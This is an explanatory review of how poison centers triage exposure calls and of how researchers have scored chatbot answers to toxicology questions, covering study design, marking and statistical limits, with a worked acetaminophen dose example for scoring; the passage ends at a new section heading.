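# Evaluations of chatbot answers to toxicology and accidental-poisoning questions

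## How a poison center handles a call

A poison center is a telephone service that advises the public and clinicians on poisonings. Nurses, pharmacists and doctors trained in toxicology answer the calls. Since 2023, researchers have put the same kinds of questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (systems that learn patterns from large amounts of text and generate new text from them). Some of these tests use toxicology exam questions, while others use simulated poisonings or questions that parents ask poison centers. The scores are hard to interpret without some idea of how a poison center handles a call.

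The first American poison center opened in 1953 at St. Luke's Hospital in Chicago, where staff advised doctors and nurses by telephone and kept toxicology information on index cards. By the 1970s the country had more than 600 centers, with widely varying resources and guidelines. Accreditation standards then led to their consolidation into 53 regional centers, reached through one national number, 1-800-222-1222. This history comes from *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments* (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization RAND, funded by America's Poison Centers, which accredits the centers. Specialists in poison information, generally registered nurses and pharmacists, do much of the triage, deciding how urgently a person needs care and where.

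All the centers contribute to a shared database, the National Poison Data System, whose latest annual report covers 2024. America's Poison Centers (2026) reports 2,418,426 cases that year, of which 2,092,689 were human exposures and most of the rest were requests for information. An exposure is any contact with a possibly harmful substance, whether or not it causes illness. The term covers both a toddler who licks dish soap and an adult in intensive care after an overdose. National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports that 83 percent of exposures were nontoxic, minimally toxic or had at most a minor effect.

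Children under six account for about 40 percent of exposures, according to the National Safety Council's reading of the same annual report. *Trends in pediatric household cleaning product exposures*, an analysis of 633,317 cases in children under six from 2016 to 2023, found that 74 percent of the children were one or two years old and 97.2 percent of the exposures happened in the child's own home. Nearly all exposures at this age are accidents, and 97 percent have at most a minor effect. But between 2020 and 2024, the centers learned of 189 children under six who died after exposure to a single substance, and pain medicines were the most common cause.

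The share of cases that stay at home depends on which calls one counts. Nationally, 66.6 percent of the 2024 exposures needed no more than observation and advice where they happened. But about a quarter of cases reach the centers from healthcare facilities, where a clinician wants advice about a patient who is already there. Excluding them raises the national share to roughly 88 percent, though the two percentages may not be calculated from the same set of cases. Local figures are similar. Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Reports* give 93 percent for exposures in homes in 2025, and Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* gives more than 90 percent for a center in Virginia. The share is probably higher for children under six than for adults, because so few of these children come to harm.

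### From the first question to the call-back

If the patient has trouble breathing, is hard to wake or is having a seizure, the caller should call an ambulance (911 in the US) rather than a poison center. Rutgers Health, whose medical school houses the New Jersey center, gives the public this advice.

If the patient is stable, the specialist collects the facts for a risk assessment. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Emergency Toxicology* (Yong, Tung and colleagues, 2025) lists these as the agent, the dose, the time of ingestion, the route, the drug's formulation and the patient's underlying health conditions. When the caller is a parent, the specialist usually starts by asking them to fetch the container and read out the label, because one brand name can cover several strengths and drug combinations, and an extended-release tablet keeps releasing its drug long after a plain one has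 finished.

The specialist then estimates how much the child swallowed. Few parents saw the child drink, so the specialist asks how full the bottle was the day before, how much is left, and how much spilled. When nobody knows, the cautious practice is to assume the child swallowed the largest amount that could be missing. Sometimes there was no exposure, for example when the missing pills are found under the sofa. The centers logged 5,082 confirmed nonexposures in 2024.

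The specialist then asks for the patient's age and weight, since toxicologists state many toxic doses for children in milligrams of drug per kilogram of body weight. The time of the exposure matters because a child who looks well after ten minutes may not have absorbed much yet. For some substances, a child who has no symptoms after a few hours is out of danger. This isn't true of acetaminophen (the pain and fever medicine also known as paracetamol), because the liver injury it causes shows late. The specialist also asks about the route, since bleach in the eye is a different problem from swallowed bleach, and about symptoms, illnesses and other medicines.

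Intent can override the other facts of a case. In 2024, 60.2 percent of exposures among 13-to-19-year-olds were intentional, and across all ages 7.6 percent of intentional exposures ended in a major effect or death, compared with 0.3 percent of unintentional ones. A person who took tablets to harm themselves may understate how many they took, and needs a psychiatric assessment whatever the dose.

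Triage leads to a disposition, the place where the patient should receive care. A poison center mainly chooses between home and an emergency department. A chatbot can also tell the user to call a poison center, and researchers must decide whether to count that as the right answer, a safe answer or an evasion.

The specialist tells callers who stay at home what to give the child and what not to give, which symptoms to watch for and for how long, and when to go to hospital after all. Staff later call back to check on the patient, adjust the advice and record the outcome. At seven centers that Metz and colleagues looked at more closely, the first conversation about an exposure averaged 10.8 minutes, and telephone cases averaged 1.6 follow-ups. A center's first judgment does not have to be perfect because staff will notice a mistake a few hours later, which is easy to overlook when comparing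 first answers.

### One bottle, two children

A worked example shows how much can depend on one of these facts. Its figures illustrate how researchers score answers and are not a guide to handling a real exposure.

Suppose a child drinks 60 mL of liquid acetaminophen at a strength of 32 mg/mL, which contains 60 × 32 = 1,920 mg of acetaminophen. The dose is 1,920 ÷ 12 = 160 mg/kg if the child weighs 12 kg, or 213 mg/kg if the child weighs 9 kg.

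US sources often give 200 mg/kg as the threshold for sending a young child to hospital after a single dose. *Comparison of Three-Bag Method Acetylcysteine Versus Two-Bag Method Acetylcysteine*, a review of ways to give the antidote, defines pediatric toxicity as beginning with a single dose above the same number. A definition of toxicity is not quite a referral rule, and a center may well send children in at lower doses, so it is best to treat 200 here as a round number for the arithmetic.

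By that threshold, the heavier child can stay at home if nothing else about the call is worrying, while the lighter one goes to an emergency department for a blood test. The advice changes at 9.6 kg, about the weight of an average one-year-old boy. So a parent who reports only that a toddler drank 60 mL of children's acetaminophen has left out the weight, which decides the case. An adviser can ask for it, assume the worst, or explain what to do above and below 9.6 kg. Simply telling the parent to stay at home or go to hospital without knowing the weight is a guess, even when the advice is correct.

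The other facts can change the assessment just as easily. If the parent of the same 12 kg child misjudged the volume and the child drank 75 mL, one tablespoon more than the estimate, the dose reaches 200 mg/kg. If the bottle instead held a stronger liquid, at 50 mg/mL, the original 60 mL comes to 250 mg/kg. Earlier doses count too, because the review also treats 200 mg/kg as toxic when it builds up over 24 hours of repeated dosing. It gives the normal dose for a child under 12 as 15 mg/kg, so a feverish 12 kg child who had already had three normal doses that day would reach 160 + 45 = 205 mg/kg, and a parent might never think to mention those earlier doses.

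Clinicians also differ on what dose they consider toxic. Yesil and Ozdemir (2018), in *Evaluation of the children with acute acetaminophen overdose and intravenous N-acetylcysteine treatment*, followed 59 patients at a Turkish hospital and defined a toxic dose as anything above 150 mg/kg. This was the study's own definition and may not match Turkish national policy. Both children in the example exceed that threshold. After assessing the dose, the doctors decided who needed the antidote by using the Rumack-Matthew nomogram, a chart that plots the level of the drug in the blood against the hours since ingestion. Twenty-four of the 59 patients received it.

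This complicates scoring a chatbot, because researchers compare each reply with a reference answer, which their study treats as correct. If a chatbot sends the 12 kg child to hospital, a study that uses 200 mg/kg will mark the reply as a mistake, while a study that uses 150 mg/kg will mark the same reply as right.

### Two kinds of error

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than it needs. If 200 mg/kg is again the standard, keeping the 9 kg child at home is under-triage, and sending the 12 kg child to the emergency department is over-triage.

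Under-triage is the more frightening error. With acetaminophen, for example, a child who stays at home doesn't get N-acetylcysteine, the antidote that prevents liver injury. Over-triage is mostly safe for one child, who may spend some hours in a waiting room and perhaps get a needle, but the expense adds up across two million exposures a year. Metz and colleagues put the average cost of an exposure case at $85 in 2024, far below that of an emergency department visit, and they count avoided visits among the centers' main savings. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would eliminate those savings.

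An evaluation's accuracy score also depends on its mix of cases. Only 1.5 percent of exposures in children under six led to a moderate, major or fatal effect in 2024. Judged by outcomes, an adviser who told every parent to stay at home would look right nearly all the time, but would fail almost exactly those children who needed help. An adviser who sent every child to hospital would never under-triage, but would be wrong about most children. Because a single accuracy percentage can make the first adviser look excellent, a useful evaluation has to report under-triage and over-triage separately, along with the number of serious cases.

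### What a chatbot does differently

In a tracking poll by KFF, a US health policy organization, 32 percent of adults had asked a chatbot a health question in the past year, the Illinois news outlet Shaw Local reports. The figure covers all health questions, and the number about poisoning isn't given. Requests to poison centers for information began falling well before chatbots arrived. They dropped steeply from 2011 to 2023, which Metz and colleagues tentatively attribute to the spread of other online sources. Calls about actual exposures declined only slightly over the same years.

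Seven of the 46 poison centers in RAND's survey let people text or chat online with trained staff, so typing instead of talking does not by itself distinguish a chatbot from a poison center. These exchanges take longer than calls, at 16.7 minutes by text and 13.5 by chat, and staff move more than a tenth of them to the telephone. However, the services are new and the numbers are small.

A fixed-rule online tool gives advice that experts prepared in advance, with no human in the conversation. In *AI Medical Diagnosis*, a page for the public, America's Poison Centers describes its tool at PoisonHelp.org as an algorithm that uses the user's information and the substance to give a recommendation that experts wrote and keep up to date. The same entries lead to the same advice. Such tools can also have strict limits. For example, webPOISONCONTROL, a similar service, gives no triage recommendation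 for infants under six months or people over 79, according to National Capital Poison Center's *webPOISONCONTROL Data Analysis Dashboard*.

A general-purpose chatbot has neither the specialist nor the fixed rules. It generates a reply to whatever the user types, which makes it more flexible than a form. It can handle a rambling, misspelled account of the accident, and it can ask for the child's weight. But nothing forces it to ask before it answers, and two parents who describe the same accident in different words may get different advice. It also doesn't ordinarily check back in four hours to see how the child is. Drummond complains that chatbots are inconsistent even about asking whether the patient is a child or an adult. She may be right, but she writes for a hospital system that runs a poison center, and she offers no test results.

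The New Jersey center has published a case in which a 32-year-old pregnant woman accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI platform what to do. The platform offered no diagnosis or treatment and only advised her to call the Poison Help line. Specialists there reviewed which medicine she had taken, how far along the pregnancy was and her other individual circumstances, then decided on the next step. Rutgers Health presents the platform's response as the right one, and on the facts given it was. However, this is a single case that a poison center had every reason to publicize, so it doesn't show how often chatbots reply that way.

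## Tests with examination questions and clinical cases

Researchers have tested how often chatbots handle poisonings correctly by giving them sets of questions and counting the right answers. Many early sets came from medical education. Textbooks and old exams supply questions written by toxicologists, along with agreed answers, so a small team can run such a test quickly.

*ChatGPT in Clinical Toxicology* (Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos, 2023) reports the smallest of these tests and one of the first. The researchers gave the version of ChatGPT released on February 13, 2023 a case of poisoning by organophosphates, a group of insecticides that disrupt the nervous system, and then generated a second answer. Both answers were right and explained the reasoning well, but the researchers gave this little weight, since hardly any practitioner, in their view, would miss the case. They thought the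 hard part in real life was taking the history and recognizing the signs, both of which were already done in the written case.

Larger evaluations involve more steps. Researchers choose the questions and set a reference answer for each. They put the questions to the chatbot, preferably more than once, and someone marks the replies. Then they compare the score with that of another chatbot or of people who took the same test. Choices at any of these steps can change the final percentage.

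### Where the questions come from

A language model's training data may contain published exam questions and their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. The organophosphate case, for example, came from a 2018 presentation that was available online. A correct reply to such a question may be memorized, and the model could still fail on a similar case with different details.

In *The Potential and Pitfalls of ChatGPT in Toxicological Emergencies*, Kuas, Çanakçı and colleagues (2025) used questions from the study guide to Goldfrank's, a standard toxicology textbook. ChatGPT answered 89 percent correctly, while medical trainees averaged 56 percent. Because the guide is a published book, it may have been in ChatGPT's training data, and outsiders can't tell how much of this large gap comes from memorization.

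*ToxPipe* (Combs, Saddler and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on the largest and oldest set of questions, 474 multiple-choice questions from exams that the American Board of Toxicology set between 2000 and 2007. The average score was 0.89 out of 1. The authors warn that the questions may well be in the model's training data, but they did not test this. One easy check is to change a detail that decides the answer. In the acetaminophen example above, reducing the child's weight from 12 kg to 9 kg reverses the advice, and a model that had memorized the original would probably still advise keeping the child at home.

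Multiple-choice questions also help a chatbot by showing it the right answer among the options. With five options, random guessing scores 20 percent on average. Combs and colleagues suspect that the format raised the model's exam scores, and the same model did worse on open questions. It averaged 0.78 on questions about the effects of well-known chemicals on humans and 0.56 on questions about more obscure effects in rats. However, the open questions also covered different subjects from the exam, and the rat score comes from only 12 prompts.

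Writing new cases avoids most of the contamination problem. *Assessing the Performance of ChatGPT in Medical Toxicology Through Simulated Case Scenarios* (Altundağ, Korkut and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT-4o on ten cases that a toxicologist wrote based on the ways poisoned patients might arrive at an emergency department. The model averaged 90.88 percent across stabilization, diagnosis, and treatment and follow-up. It passed nine cases and was graded "improvable" on the tenth.

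In *Validation of AI-Generated Toxicology Vignettes in Singapore*, Ngo, Kolhe and Rajaratnam (2025) had ChatGPT-4.0 write ten vignettes (short written cases) and asked five toxicologists to rate them without telling them who wrote them. The vignettes averaged 20.1 points out of 24. They scored lowest, 2.69 out of 4, on how typical the poison was of local practice. Chatbots therefore make new cases easy to produce, but a test built this way could favor poisonings that are easy to write about over those that actually happen.

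### Asking the same question again

Chatbots generate their replies partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on another. Testing each question only once in a study doesn't show whether a chatbot can answer it reliably.

Qiu and Zhou (2024), in *Assessing the accuracy and consistency of answers by ChatGPT*, tested GPT-3.5 on all 44 single-choice questions about carbon monoxide poisoning from a Chinese exam-revision app. On December 29, 2023, they asked each question ten times in Chinese and ten times in English translation. GPT-3.5 answered correctly 61.1 percent of the time in Chinese and 57 percent in English. The gap was wider on questions about treatment, with 65 percent correct in Chinese and 49 percent in English.

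The researchers measured consistency with Shannon entropy, which in their results ranged from 0, when all ten runs agreed, to 1, when they split evenly. In English, 24 of the 44 questions had an entropy of 0. The model answered 15 of those 24 correctly every time and the other nine incorrectly every time, so a user who repeats a question to check the answer can get the same mistake again. On two questions, the model was right in all ten Chinese runs and wrong in all ten English runs.

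The answers may also be less consistent than the entropy figures suggest. Qiu and Zhou describe counting each distinct answer, but every value in the table matches a calculation that sorts answers only into right and wrong. If they calculated entropy that way, a question that drew three different wrong answers would count as perfectly consistent.

In *Emergency Medicine Assistants in the Field of Toxicology*, Bedel, Bedel and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Gemini on 20 five-option questions based on Tintinalli's, a standard emergency medicine textbook. They put the questions to each chatbot 20 times over 20 days, changing the order. GPT-3.5 averaged 9.9 correct answers out of 20 and Gemini 11.3. The 28 physicians who took the test, nearly all of them emergency residents, averaged 9.82.

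The chatbots and residents had similar total scores but missed different questions, which counts against the authors' conclusion that the chatbots respond much as residents do. On 17 of the 20 questions, GPT-3.5 was either right in at least 18 runs or wrong in at least 17. It got one question wrong in all 20 runs, though 22 of the 28 physicians got it right. Gemini was right every time on two questions that GPT-3.5 always got wrong.

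Asking each question ten times shows how stable the answers are, but it does not add new questions. Calculated from the scores of the 44 separate questions, the margin of error around Qiu and Zhou's English result of 57 percent is about 12 points either way, much larger than the difference between the two languages. Treating the 440 English answers as independent gives a margin of about 5 points, which is too small because the ten answers to one question tend to be right or wrong together.

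*Assessing 4 artificial intelligence systems' knowledge of a subspecialty of emergency medicine* (Nogué-Xarau, Amigó-Tadín and Ríos-Guillermo, 2024) reports a May 2023 test of ChatGPT, Bing, Bard and LuzIA, an assistant used through WhatsApp, on 30 multiple-choice questions in Spanish. Bing scored highest, with 21 correct answers. When a chatbot got a question wrong, the researchers reworded the question more clearly and asked again, which raised Bing's score to 24. Because they repeated only the questions it had missed, its score could not fall. Random guessing on those nine questions, each with five options, would produce about two correct answers on average, compared with the three Bing gained after the rewording.

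Altundağ and colleagues also report a second test, in which ChatGPT-4o's average rose from 90.88 to 97.22 percent, and take this as evidence that its performance can improve. Perhaps it can, but a parent who gets a wrong answer doesn't know to ask again.

Asking a different chatbot may not help much either. In the Spanish test, all four systems got the same five questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, all four should have missed the same question less than once in 30 questions. Some of the five may have been badly worded, which the authors suspect is true of questions that chatbots miss. Still, agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who worked separately.

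### Who marks the answers

Marking multiple-choice answers takes little judgment, although someone has to decide which option is correct. In the Spanish study, one author had written the questions, and he and a colleague marked the answers. Marking free-text replies requires more judgment, so the choice of raters matters more.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Management of Wasp Stings Using Large Language Models*, asked eight specialists to design 50 open questions about treating wasp stings and then rate the answers from 1 to 5. Four of the specialists had helped write the Chinese expert consensus on the subject. The researchers tested ChatGPT 4.0, "Claude Pro" and two versions of Baidu's ERNIE Bot on August 21, 2024, then gave 20 clinical cases to Claude and the older ERNIE Bot. Raters who wrote the questions and helped write the guidance know the subject well, but they may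 mark an answer down for following another country's practice.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The abstract gives ChatGPT an average of 4.5 out of 5, but the paper reports that only 13.9 percent of ChatGPT's ratings were 5s. Even if all the others were 4s, the average would be at most 4.14. ChatGPT's accuracy scores by category give an average of about 3.95. Claude still ranks first, at about 4.6, but its lead is much larger than the abstract implies.

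Pan and colleagues report a Kendall's W of 0.67 for agreement among the eight raters. This statistic runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). High agreement makes it less likely that a score depends on one strict or generous rater. But raters who agree can still be wrong, since eight people who learned from the same guideline can all miss what it leaves out.

*Performance of GPT-4o in the management of toxicological exposures* (Özer, Bulbul and colleagues, 2025) gave 30 scenarios drawn from real exposures to GPT-4o and 30 emergency residents, and compared their answers with those of one medical toxicologist. It used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. On whether to give an antidote, GPT-4o scored 0.71, senior residents 0.70 and junior residents 0.45. On treatments that speed up the removal of the poison from the body, GPT-4o scored 0.63 and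 senior residents 0.55. These are respectable results for the chatbot, but because only one expert set the standard, the study could not measure disagreement among experts. Some of the "errors" on both sides may be answers that another toxicologist would accept, as with the disputed toxic dose of acetaminophen.

Raters may also score an answer more leniently or harshly when they know that a machine wrote it. Hiding the chatbots' names helps only partly, because raters may recognize a chatbot by its layout and style. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the names and shuffled the replies in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots*, a study of answers to parents' questions about vitamin D, but still described their ratings as "de-identified and randomized rather than fully blinded".

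Combs and colleagues used three language models to mark the answers, including GPT-5.5, which therefore marked some of its own work. The three gave similar scores. A more serious weakness, which they acknowledge, is that an answer earned credit for each expected point but lost none for false additions. A reply that named the right antidote but invented its dose could get full marks. Brown, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures*, noticed this kind of addition when they tested seven models on 25 rare or difficult vignettes. The model they list as GPT 4.0 sometimes added drug doses or antidote details that needed careful checking.

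### The scores and the people behind them

| Test | Chatbot and date | Items | Chatbot result | Human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdel-Messih and Kamel Boulos | ChatGPT, February 2023 release | 1 case, two answers | Both correct | None |
| Nogué-Xarau and colleagues | ChatGPT-3.5, Bing, LuzIA, Bard; May 2023 | 30 multiple-choice questions | 57% to 70% | 72% (medical students) |
| Qiu and Zhou | GPT-3.5; December 2023 | 44 single-choice questions, 10 runs per language | 61.1% Chinese, 57% English | None |
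| Bedel and colleagues | GPT-3.5, Gemini; 2024 | 20 multiple-choice questions, 20 runs | 49.5% and 56.5% | 49.1% (physicians) |
| Pan and colleagues | Claude, ChatGPT 4.0, two ERNIE Bots; August 2024 | 50 open questions | About 3.5 to 4.6 of 5 for accuracy | None |
| Altundağ and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o; published 2024 | 10 simulated cases | 90.88%, then 97.22% | None |
| Kuas and colleagues | ChatGPT; published 2025 | Goldfrank study-guide questions | 89% | 56% (trainees) |
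| Özer and colleagues | GPT-4o; published 2025 | 30 scenarios | Kappa 0.71 on antidotes | 0.70 senior, 0.45 junior residents |
| Brown and colleagues | Seven models; presented May 2026 | 25 difficult vignettes | 88% to 96% on diagnosis | None |
| Combs and colleagues | GPT-5.5; published 2026 | 474 multiple-choice questions | 0.89 of 1 | None |

Scores in the later rows are mostly higher, and newer models probably account for much of the increase. But the tests differ in difficulty, format and marking, so the scores can't be read as a trend. Researchers would need to ask each generation of models the same questions under the same conditions to separate the effect of better chatbots from that of easier tests.

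The human results come from students, trainees and physicians who were mostly still in training. None of them does the job of a poison center specialist, who answers such questions every day and can look things up. So a chatbot that outscores trainees by 33 points on the Goldfrank questions may still do worse than a specialist.

Bedel and colleagues also base part of their conclusion on finding no significant difference between the chatbots and the physicians. But a test with 20 questions can easily fail to detect a real difference. The standard deviations also measure different kinds of variation, between doctors for the physicians (3.7) and between runs of the same program for GPT-3.5 (0.71).

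### What twenty answers can show

Suppose a chatbot gets 18 of 20 questions right. Its score is 90 percent, but how well would it do on all the questions of that kind that someone might have asked? A common way to express the uncertainty is the 95 percent Wilson interval. Where p is the observed share, n the number of questions and z = 1.96, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

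If a chatbot answers 18 of 20 questions correctly (p = 0.9, n = 20), the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for its accuracy is 0.836 ± 0.137, or about 70 to 97 percent. Its true error rate on such questions could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent.

The same formula shows why the seven models of 2026 are hard to rank. The best ones diagnosed 24 of the 25 vignettes (interval 80 to 99 percent) and the worst diagnosed 22 (70 to 96 percent). Brown and colleagues report p = 0.88 for the comparison, which means that chance alone would often produce differences at least as large, so a two-vignette difference is a poor basis for choosing a model.

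Even more caution is needed when a test finds no dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is r, the chance of seeing none in 20 independent questions is (1 − r)²⁰, which is 5 percent when r is about 14 percent. So after 20 answers with none dangerous, a researcher can say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate is below about 14 percent. For ten cases the limit is 26 percent, and for a single case, such as the organophosphate one, it is 95 percent. Lowering the limit to below 1 percent takes 299 answers with none dangerous.

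These calculations assume that the questions are a random sample of the ones that matter, and exam questions are not. But a small random sample would often miss serious cases. Only 1.5 percent of young children's exposures have serious effects, so about three in four random samples of 20 would include none. Researchers therefore have good reason to include a larger share of dangerous cases than a poison center usually sees, though the overall percentage then no longer describes ordinary calls.

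### Which chatbot, exactly?

"ChatGPT" has referred to many different models since 2022, and a score applies only to the model tested. Pan and colleagues name "Claude Pro", a subscription that has offered several models over time, so another team could not be sure of repeating their test on the same model. Knowing the month of the test helps a little to identify the model, but a company can change a model without changing its name.

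Web access also matters, because a chatbot that can search can look up answers during the test and might even find the answer key. It can also cite its sources. In the Spanish test, all 97 of Bing's references existed, while about 90 percent of Bard's were invented. Extra material does not always improve the answers. When Combs and colleagues connected GPT-5.5 to a library of toxicology reports, its exam score stayed at 0.89 and its score on the human-toxicity questions fell from 0.78 to 0.71. They suspect that badly processed documents were partly to blame.

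Chatbot studies in other areas of medicine have the same gaps. In August 2025, an international group published a checklist, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART). The CHART Collaborative (2025) explains in *Reporting guideline for chatbot health advice studies* that uneven reporting had made such studies hard to interpret. The checklist has 12 main items, and 531 stakeholders and a panel of 48 experts helped to develop it (Huo, 2025). Researchers who follow it report details such as the model's identity, how they accessed it, the test dates, the prompts and how they judged the answers.

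In their vitamin D study, Shi and colleagues name the five chatbots they tested and give the dates, May 10 to 15, 2026. They entered each of 44 questions once, in a new chat, and warn readers to treat the results as a snapshot. They did not record which subscription tiers they used, and they could not confirm which variant of DeepSeek had answered. They judged 20 of the 220 replies (9 percent) unsafe. The details they report make it fairly clear what that figure refers to, which is the purpose of a reporting checklist such as CHART. Following CHART does not make a sample larger or a reference answer better, and most of the toxicology tests described here came out before it or soon after.

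### From a written case to a parent's message

Even if a chatbot answers 90 percent of clinical toxicology cases correctly, a parent may not be able to rely on it. The knowledge that solves a case should help with a question from home, but a written case usually gives the patient's age, the substance, the time and the findings, because its author has decided which facts the reader needs. Yong and colleagues note that people who report their own poisonings may leave out the timing, the dose or even the substance.

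A hypothetical example shows how much missing information can matter. Suppose a chatbot gives correct advice in 90 percent of complete cases, half of all parents leave out a fact that decides the answer, and the chatbot asks for that fact half the time. A quarter of the conversations then continue without it. If the advice in those is right only half the time, the overall rate of correct advice is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 50 = 80 percent. The missing facts double the rate of wrong advice from 10 to 20 percent, but an exam measures only the 90 percent accuracy on complete cases.

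The answers also serve different readers. A reply that correctly recommends N-acetylcysteine tells a resident which antidote to give and earns a point on a clinical test, but it is nearly useless to a parent unless it also says to go to hospital now. Kuas and colleagues found that ChatGPT did worse on pediatric questions and complex cases than on the rest of the study guide. The weakness on pediatric questions matters because many exposures involve small children.

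Exams could also make chatbots look worse than they would be at home. Few calls about small children are as hard as the vignettes that Brown and colleagues chose. A chatbot might fail questions about rare poisons and still give good advice about dish soap. Exam scores could therefore overstate or understate the quality of advice to parents, and to measure it, researchers have to test the questions that parents ask.

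Altundağ and colleagues answer such doubts by noting that many countries have too few toxicologists and poison centers, so the alternative to a chatbot may be no expert advice. This is a serious argument, and it is strongest for an emergency doctor who has nobody to call. That doctor can take the history, examine the patient and notice when a suggested dose looks wrong. The clinical tests come fairly close to that situation, and GPT-4o's agreement with a toxicologist on antidotes suggests that it could help, at least as a second opinion.

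The argument is weaker for a parent at home. If no poison center exists, a chatbot should be compared with what the parent would otherwise do, such as searching the web, asking a neighbor or going to the nearest clinic. Comparing it with residents gives little information about that. Language also matters, since GPT-3.5 always answered some questions correctly in Chinese and incorrectly in English. Altundağ and colleagues nonetheless conclude from their ten cases that ChatGPT could serve as a "next-generation poison information center". Those cases described patients in an emergency department, but a large part of a poison center's work is deciding who needs to go to an emergency department.

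## Accuracy on the questions that the public asks

There is little evidence on how accurately chatbots answer ordinary poisoning questions, and most of what is useful comes from related subjects. Ideally, researchers would type callers' opening words from several hundred recorded poison center calls into a chatbot and compare its replies with the specialists' advice. A search of *Clinical Toxicology* and of abstracts from the North American and European toxicology congresses between 2023 and 2026 found no such study. It also found no scored set of lay questions about small children's ingestions, medication errors, mushrooms or button batteries. Congress abstracts are hard to search, so a few small tests may well exist.

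The California Poison Control System says that people often ask it some version of "Is this bad?" According to the Oakdale Leader's *Risk Concerns When Asking AI Health Questions*, they ask about medicines taken in the wrong dose, alcohol taken with prescription drugs, cleaning products, nicotine, cannabis edibles and household items that children have swallowed. A parent might write, "My son ate one of my gummies, is this bad?" without giving the boy's age or weight, the gummy's strength or when he ate it, or making clear that it contained cannabis. Craig Smollin, a professor of emergency medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says in the same article that AI assistants can explain a substance but "can't safely evaluate an exposure". He may be right, but he offers no test results, and hardly anyone has run the tests that could settle the question.

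At least one case involving a plant is encouraging. In Turkey, hospital doctors treated a patient who was restless, confused and hallucinating two hours after drinking herbal tea. They had no botanist to ask, so they used Google's Gemini, which identified a seed as *Datura stramonium*, a poisonous plant. Yong and colleagues, who cite this 2024 case report, say that the treatment worked and a botanist later confirmed the identification. The doctors could also see that the symptoms fitted the plant, which a parent can't do when a toddler has chewed a leaf but still looks healthy.

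### Ten questions for chatbots and toxicologists

Yong and colleagues also write that experts often could not distinguish ChatGPT's answers from those of toxicologists, citing two studies. One is about using language models to write up poison center calls for the medical record, which is a different task from advising the caller. The other compares chatbots with toxicologists, but its results don't support the claim very well.

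In *Comparing answers of artificial intelligence systems and clinical toxicologists to questions*, Nogué-Xarau, Ríos-Guillermo and Amigó-Tadín put ten questions about poisoning to Copilot, Bard, LuzIA and ChatGPT, and to four clinical toxicologists. They then sent 24 toxicology experts one chatbot answer and one toxicologist's answer to each question and asked them which was which. The experts judged that 59 of the 240 chatbot answers, or about 25 percent, were written by a toxicologist (21 certainly and 38 probably). They couldn't decide on 13 and correctly attributed the other 168, or 70 percent, to a chatbot. If they had been guessing, they would have attributed about half of the chatbot answers to a toxicologist.

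The experts rated the text of 61.3 percent of ChatGPT's answers as excellent, compared with 26.3 to 34.4 percent for the other three chatbots. For the knowledge that the answers seemed to reflect, they gave ChatGPT an average of 8.03 out of 10 and the others about 7 each. Neither scale measures correctness directly. An expert would presumably mark down a gross mistake, but a fluent answer could still score well on both scales with a slightly wrong toxic dose, which is the part that matters to a parent.

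### Questions to drug-information services

Like poison centers, drug-information services answer real questions as they arrive. Pharmacists at Long Island University in New York tested the free version of ChatGPT on 39 questions that their own service had received, and reported in 2023 that it had answered only 10 satisfactorily. The other answers were wrong, incomplete or beside the point.

The most detailed test of this kind comes from Hannover Medical School in Germany. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) took 70 consecutive questions that clinicians sent to the school's drug-information center between June and October 2023. They pasted each question into a new ChatGPT 3.5 session in the original German, without explaining its medical abbreviations or adding instructions. Three doctors, all co-authors, then compared the chatbot's answer with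 the center's, without being told which was which.

| Rater's experience | Answers with factual errors: ChatGPT | Answers with factual errors: center | Preferred the center's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 32 of 70 | 4 of 70 | 69 of 70 |
| 4 years | 23 of 70 | 5 of 70 | 68 of 70 |
| 23 years | 39 of 70 | 12 of 70 | 70 of 70 |

ChatGPT did badly by every rater's count, but its exact error rate is uncertain because the raters often disagreed about which answers contained errors. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers consider anything under 0.667 insufficient. They suggest that the counts reflect the raters' expertise, but the least experienced doctor found more errors in ChatGPT's answers than the doctor with four years of experience did. Some of the disagreement may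 have arisen because the raters sometimes counted missing information as a factual error.

Although the source of the answers was hidden, the raters also recognized the chatbot's answer in 209 of 210 judgments, so their opinion of chatbots may have affected the scores. Length perhaps partly gave it away, as ChatGPT typically wrote 186 words and the center 77. The comparison was also demanding, because the center's staff typically spent 30 to 120 minutes on an answer and a senior physician approved each one before it went out, whereas a poison center specialist usually has to advise a caller within minutes.

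Krichevsky and colleagues describe a Danish study with nearly the opposite result. Its raters judged ChatGPT 3.5 to be at least as good as the physicians on 39 of 49 clinicians' questions, and GPT-4 on 48. Scoring explains part of the difference, because the Danish study counted ties in the chatbot's favor and the Hannover study made raters choose. But ties can't explain much of it, since all three Hannover raters gave the center's answers a median of 5 out of 5 for quality of information and ChatGPT's a median of 2. The Danish raters were not independent and knew which answers came from the chatbot, so the Hannover result seems more trustworthy, though less so than if its blinding had worked.

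It is unclear how much of this carries over to poisonings at home. The patients in the Hannover questions had a median age of 62, only three questions came from pediatricians, and more than half involved drug interactions. A question about bleach in a toddler's mouth is much easier. But clinicians know which details to include in a question, and they can spot some errors in the reply.

### Questions from parents and patients

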